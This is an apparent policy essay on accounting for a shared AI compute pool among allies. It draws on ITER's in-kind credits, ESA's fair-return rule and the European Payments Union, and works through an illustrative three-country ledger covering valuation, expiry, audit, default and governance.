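Because the credit is fixed, the supplier bears any overrun. In 2005 the US Department of Energy expected to spend $1.122 billion on the American contribution. By 2013 its estimate for the same 9.09 per cent share had risen to $3.915 billion, according to *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The other members owed the United States nothing for the difference.

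This gives each member a good reason to control its own manufacturing costs, but some of the increase had other causes. GAO attributed about $770 million of the growth since 2008 to a better understanding of what the hardware would cost, and $544 million to delays. Some delays came from limits on American funding. Others followed an international review in 2007, which called for extensive design changes and held up the specifications that American suppliers needed. Delays can cost a country money even when it delivers its own contribution on time, because it has to wait for the other members.

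The members have softened the rule in two ways. Each year, the ITER Organization adjusts credit values when the project changes what a supplier has to provide. The United States also agreed to supply some additional hardware only up to a cost cap, and the ITER Organization pays anything above it. Allies could reserve caps for work nobody has done before, such as testing a new kind of AI agent, and use fixed values for routine work.

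In 2024 ITER's members moved the end of assembly from 2025 to 2035 and the end of the project from 2042 to 2059. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER have increased legal, technical* reports that EU auditors put the extra cost to the European contribution at €4.2 billion and doubt that the EU's nuclear budget will be enough. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* puts the extra cost for the whole project at only about €5 billion. Europe pays less than half of the total, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless they cover different costs. The American part was a little over 54 per cent complete in February 2026, according to US ITER's *Project Update* (2026).

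Defective parts caused some of ITER's delay. Sözcü reports that leak tests in late 2021 exposed cracks in the cooling pipes of the reactor's thermal shield. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to remove a module it had already installed. Under the 2012 contract for measuring equipment, the American side must repair faults for up to two years after the first acceptance tests. Computing time is easier to check, because a user knows within hours whether a chip works.

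### Fair return at the European Space Agency

ESA's member states instead pay money into its programmes. ESA places contracts with companies, and each state expects its own companies to win work roughly in proportion to what it paid. ESA measures this "fair return" with a coefficient, which is a country's share of contracts divided by its share of contributions. A country that pays 10 per cent and whose companies win 8 per cent of the work has a coefficient of 0.8. ESA also weights contracts by their technological interest, to prevent a state from getting only construction work while others get the electronics.

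ITER and ESA both serve the political purpose of letting governments spend their contributions at home. An ITER member chooses its own suppliers and absorbs their cost overruns, whereas ESA chooses the suppliers and participating states share the overruns. A state can leave an optional ESA programme if costs rise by more than 20 per cent.

Fair return makes valuation simpler because every contribution is a sum of money and every contract has a price. ESA may still get poor value if it has to reject the best bid to keep a country's share of contracts from falling too far below its share of funding. The method suits countries whose companies can do the work. If allies applied it to data centres, Japan could win back its payments by supplying chip-making equipment and Canada by supplying electricity. Kenya, whose main contribution to the AI institutes' joint tests was language expertise, might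 pay in cash and win very little contract work, so a credit for testing would suit it better.

### Netting and the European Payments Union

Intelsat offset what it owed each member against what that member owed it. Members with a common unit of account can also offset debts that run in a circle. Suppose A owes B 30, B owes C 30 and C owes A 20, a total of 80. A owes 10 more than it is owed, B owes as much as it is owed, and C is owed 10 more than it owes. One transfer of 10 from A to C settles all three debts.

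If each pair of countries settled separately, no debts would cancel out, because no two of them owe each other. Western Europe had this problem after the Second World War. Governments restricted currency exchange, so France could not use a surplus with Italy to pay for a deficit with Belgium. They managed trade through about 200 bilateral agreements, and each country tried to keep its trade with every partner close to balance.

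The European Payments Union replaced this system in July 1950 and ran until December 1958. Each month the central banks told the Bank for International Settlements in Basel what they owed one another, and the Bank reduced each country's debts and claims to one balance with the Union. A country in deficit therefore owed money to the Union rather than to individual members such as Italy or Belgium.

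The Union also lent to its members, each of which had a quota equal to 15 per cent of its 1949 trade with the others. At first, a country whose deficit reached its quota paid 40 per cent of it in gold or dollars and borrowed the rest. Members raised the gold or dollar share to 50 per cent in 1954 and 75 per cent in 1955. The United States provided $350 million of working capital so that the Union could pay creditors before it collected from debtors.

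Over its life the Union handled about $46 billion of surpluses and deficits between pairs of countries. Netting cancelled a little over 40 per cent of them, and roughly another quarter was cancelled when countries in deficit later moved into surplus. Members paid less than a quarter of the total in gold or dollars. Trade among members more than doubled, though economic recovery and the removal of import quotas also contributed.

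The European Payments Union nearly failed in its first months. By late 1950 West Germany had used up its quota of $320 million. The Union's managing board sent two economists to investigate, then supported a further loan of $120 million on condition that the German government restrained demand. Germany repaid the loan within months and later became the Union's largest creditor. A compute pool would need a body with similar discretion, because a member might draw heavily on the pool for good reasons, and an automatic suspension could ruin a project that was close to succeeding.

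### A ledger for three countries

Suppose that A, B and C share compute for a year. They measure it in "standard hours", each equal to one hour on an agreed reference chip and priced at €2. All figures are illustrative.

State A provides 1 million GPU-hours on the reference chip. State B provides 1.2 million hours on chips half as fast, which count as 600,000 standard hours. State C has no chips to spare and provides 20 staff-years of model testing. If a staff-year is worth €150,000, C has contributed €3 million, or 1.5 million standard hours at €2 each. If a staff-year is worth €75,000, C has contributed half as much.

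| Country | Credit at €150,000 a staff-year | Share | Hours received | Credit at €75,000 a staff-year | Share | Hours received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 32% | 516,000 | 1,000,000 | 43% | 681,000 |
| B | 600,000 | 19% | 310,000 | 600,000 | 26% | 409,000 |
| C | 1,500,000 | 48% | 774,000 | 750,000 | 32% | 511,000 |
| Total | 3,100,000 | | 1,600,000 | 2,350,000 | | 1,600,000 |

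At the higher salary, the members hold 3.1 million hours of credit, but A and B have supplied only 1.6 million hours of computing. Testing earns credit but adds no chips, so the pool has to scale every credit down to about 52 hours for each 100 earned.

A puts in a million hours and gets back 516,000, but it also receives C's test results. ITER gives every member all of its scientific results and intellectual property, whatever the member's share, and the allies could do the same with test reports, except those too sensitive to circulate. They would then only need to divide resources that two countries cannot use at once, such as compute time.

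Scaling down therefore works like a levy for testing. A and B together give up 774,000 hours, worth €1.55 million. C bears the remaining €1.45 million of its €3 million contribution, because it receives fewer hours than it earned. Each country pays 48 per cent of its contribution. This split is reasonable if all three wanted €3 million of testing.

If C sent 40 staff-years of testing instead of 20, its credit would rise to 3 million hours, its share of the computing would reach 65 per cent, and A would receive only 348,000 hours. That would be a problem if only C wanted the extra testing. The members can prevent this by deciding each year how much testing they want before anyone earns credit for it. They could also pay C in cash and divide the hours between A and B, but C would then no longer be exchanging work for compute, which was the point of letting it contribute in kind.

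### Cost or replacement value

The choice of salary shifts 263,000 hours between C and its partners, so the members will argue about it. The lower salary might be what C pays its testers, and the higher one what A would pay to hire equally good testers.

Actual cost is easy to check against the payroll, but it gives a country with lower costs less credit for the same work, as with EuroHPC's electricity bills. Replacement value credits C for what it saves the others, though they save money only if they would otherwise have hired somebody to do the test.

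A third option, drawn from ITER's approach, is to set a fixed value for the finished work. The members could agree to credit C with 300,000 standard hours for a full cyberattack test of a new model, granting part of the credit when C delivers the test plan and the rest when the others accept the report. C would receive the same credit whether the job took three staff-years or five. It would have no reason to inflate its staff hours, but it might cut corners, so the others would need to check the report's quality before accepting it.

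The members should not fix prices for contributions in kind too early. The Department of Energy made its $1.122 billion estimate before ITER's design was complete, and a new kind of test is equally hard to price in advance. The members could value the first run of a test at its actual cost, up to a cap, and use that experience to set a fixed value for later runs.

### Ageing chips and the unit of account

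ITER's unit gains value in euros as consumer prices rise, whereas the price of a computing hour tends to fall. If the price of a standard hour dropped from €2 to €1.40, 20 staff-years at €150,000 would be worth 2.14 million hours instead of 1.5 million. C's share of the pool would rise from 48 to 57 per cent without C doing any more testing. A and B might accept this because their hours would be cheaper to replace, but they should know about it before they sign. Or the members could fix the exchange rate between testing and computing for two or three years, and C would bear the fall in price.

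They also need to agree on how fast each chip is. The answer depends on the job, as the wide range of estimates for the GB300 and the H200 showed, and B will prefer the job on which its chips perform best. If the members rated B's chips at 0.8 of the reference instead of 0.5, B's credit would rise from 600,000 to 960,000 hours. Testing every type of chip once a year on a mixture of jobs that members actually run would leave less room for bargaining. Hours already delivered should keep the rating that applied when they were delivered.

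For promises that last several years, the amount of computing work matters more than the number of chips. If B promises 600,000 standard hours a year, measured against a fixed reference chip, it can meet the promise with fewer, newer chips. The members can still adopt a faster reference chip later if they convert old promises at the same time.

### Peak hours and unused credits

An hour that the owner can reclaim without notice is worth less than a reserved one. A country training a model needs many chips together for weeks, while one analysing old test results can wait until chips are free. The members might count a reserved hour as one standard hour and an interruptible hour as half. If B offered only interruptible time, its credit would fall from 600,000 to 300,000 standard hours. The same weights have to apply when members use the pool. Otherwise a reserved hour would use up no more credit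 than an interruptible one, and everybody would ask for reserved time.

A pool also cannot store computing for later, because an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. Suppose the three countries use half of their hours in the first year and save the rest. The pool wastes 800,000 hours, and in the second year the members can claim 2.4 million hours from chips that still provide only 1.6 million. The Payments Union, by contrast, could carry balances from month to month because members could eventually settle them in gold.

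Credits for computing time should expire, perhaps after a year, with 10 per cent allowed to carry over. That could be harsh on a small country whose researchers are not ready in time, so members could let it sell unused hours to another member or trade them for hours in a later year. If one member reserves chips for another and they go unused, the second member should still lose the credit unless it cancels early enough for someone else to use them.

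### Audit and secrecy

Computing time should be fairly easy to audit, since cloud operators already measure it for billing. Staff time is harder to audit. Science|Business reports that when EU auditors examined the bloc's joint research bodies, the errors they found were mainly incorrect declarations of staff costs, including wrongly calculated hourly and daily rates. These errors occurred even though claimants had detailed rules and grant officers to check them. This is another argument for pricing a completed test rather than the staff hours behind it.

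The same auditors found that, by the end of 2024, EuroHPC had received 0.3 per cent (€2.7 million) of the €900 million it expected from its private members for 2021–27. The slow start of the EU's programmes explains some of the shortfall in its joint bodies. A pool that had handed out computing time against those promises would have received almost nothing in return by then.

ITER's seven members each appoint one person to the board that audits its accounts, and in April 2025 the auditors from China, Russia, the United States and the other members all signed the same opinion. A compute pool could audit contributions of hours and money in the same way, but sensitive tests would be harder to audit. C may be unable to show every auditor a report on how a model helped to plan a cyberattack, particularly if the developer has limited who can see it. The members could appoint two or three auditors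 with security clearance to read the report and tell the rest only whether C had earned its credit.

Usage records can also reveal what a member is doing. If a defence ministry's account suddenly drew 400,000 hours of compute, the other members could guess that it was training something. To limit this, members could see only one another's quarterly totals, while auditors saw individual jobs. If members had promised to report very large training runs, they would have to make an exception for those.

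### Default and withdrawal

A supplier would be most likely to default on computing time when chips were scarce, because that is when it gains most by keeping the time for itself. Suppose A delivers only 400,000 of the million hours it promised. Replacing the other 600,000 would cost its partners €1.2 million at the ledger's price of €2 an hour, but €1.8 million if a shortage had pushed the market price to €3. A rule that only cancelled A's credit for the missing hours would leave its partners with the loss.

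ITER's contracts address this by crediting members a fixed value for what they deliver but charging them the actual cost of replacing what they don't. If the United States could not deliver its measuring equipment and no recovery plan was possible, the ITER Organization could end the arrangement, buy the equipment itself and charge the United States for the cost, including administration. The first payment would be due within 60 days. Under an equivalent rule, A would pay €1.8 million, so it would gain much less by keeping its chips in a shortage.

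Withdrawal needs a similar rule. Every ITER member except the EU could leave after the agreement had been in force for ten years, but GAO notes that a departing member still owes all of its hardware and cash for the construction phase. This protection is strong on paper, but its value depends on whether a government that has left will still deliver what it owes, and no court can easily force it to.

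It is safer to limit how much members can owe, as the Payments Union did with quotas. A compute pool could settle balances every quarter and let a member draw no more than, say, a fifth of its annual share before delivering anything. The limit should be looser for members with good reason to deliver late in the year, such as a country whose data centre opens in September.

### Whether a safety duty should earn credit

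C earns credit because it tests models for everyone. A might then ask for credit for guarding its data centre, and B for reporting incidents. If the members agreed, each safety duty would create more credits without adding any computing hours, and a country could receive computing time just for behaving responsibly.

One argument for paying anyway is that it would discourage free riding and help a poorer member afford good security. The objection is that payment invites threats. If B earned 100,000 hours of compute a year for protecting model weights, it could hint that it might protect them less well unless the rate went up. Paying would also make basic security a favour, when partners should be able to insist on it before they let B hold the weights.

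The members could give a country credit only for work it did for the others, such as testing a model for all of them or training another country's inspectors. To use the shared compute at all, each country would have to secure its own sites, report its own incidents and control re-exports. If a poor member needed better locks and guards, the others could give it a grant, which would not change its share of the compute.

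Limits on training fit neither category well. A country that gave up a large training run would have a fair claim to compensation, but the other members could not tell how large the run would have been, or whether it would have happened. If they gave credit for it, a country with no plans to train a model could announce some and then claim credit for cancelling them. The members would do better to negotiate compensation for the few countries with frontier developers when they write the agreement, and leave it out of the annual accounts.

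### Who should keep the ledger

A lead party could get the accounts running quickly. If most of the chips belonged to American companies, the United States could obtain their usage records without setting up a new organisation. It could also net debts under separate bilateral deals, as long as every partner's debts and claims were with the United States. The Payments Union worked on the same principle, with the Union as the hub. In the earlier example, A would pay the hub 10 and the hub would pay C 10.

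The partners would then depend on the hub's willingness to pay and on its calculations. As keeper of the ledger, the hub would also rate its own chips, price its partners' staff and decide whether the partners had reached a milestone. It could benefit without cheating: if A kept the accounts, it could value a staff-year at €75,000, defend that figure as the audited cost and gain 165,000 hours.

With a joint body, no member would settle such questions alone. It would cost more and take longer to set up, and its members could still deadlock over a chip rating or a salary. The Payments Union kept this manageable by dividing the work. The Bank for International Settlements did the calculations, which left little room for judgement, and a managing board drawn from member countries dealt with the exceptions.

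Allies could divide the work in much the same way. Data-centre operators would measure the hours, and the lead party would keep the running accounts. A small joint board would set chip ratings and prices once a year, approve milestones for testing and hear appeals. If the board could not agree by a deadline, the previous year's values would continue, so no member could stop the system by refusing to vote.

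Even a joint board would struggle to collect from the lead party. If the United States owed the pool a million hours and refused to deliver them, its partners could record the debt, stop sending it testers and do little else. They would be better protected if some of the shared chips were in other member countries, or if each member paid a deposit at the start. At €2 an hour, a deposit covering a quarter of A's million hours would be €500,000, which the board could use to rent chips the day after A missed a delivery.
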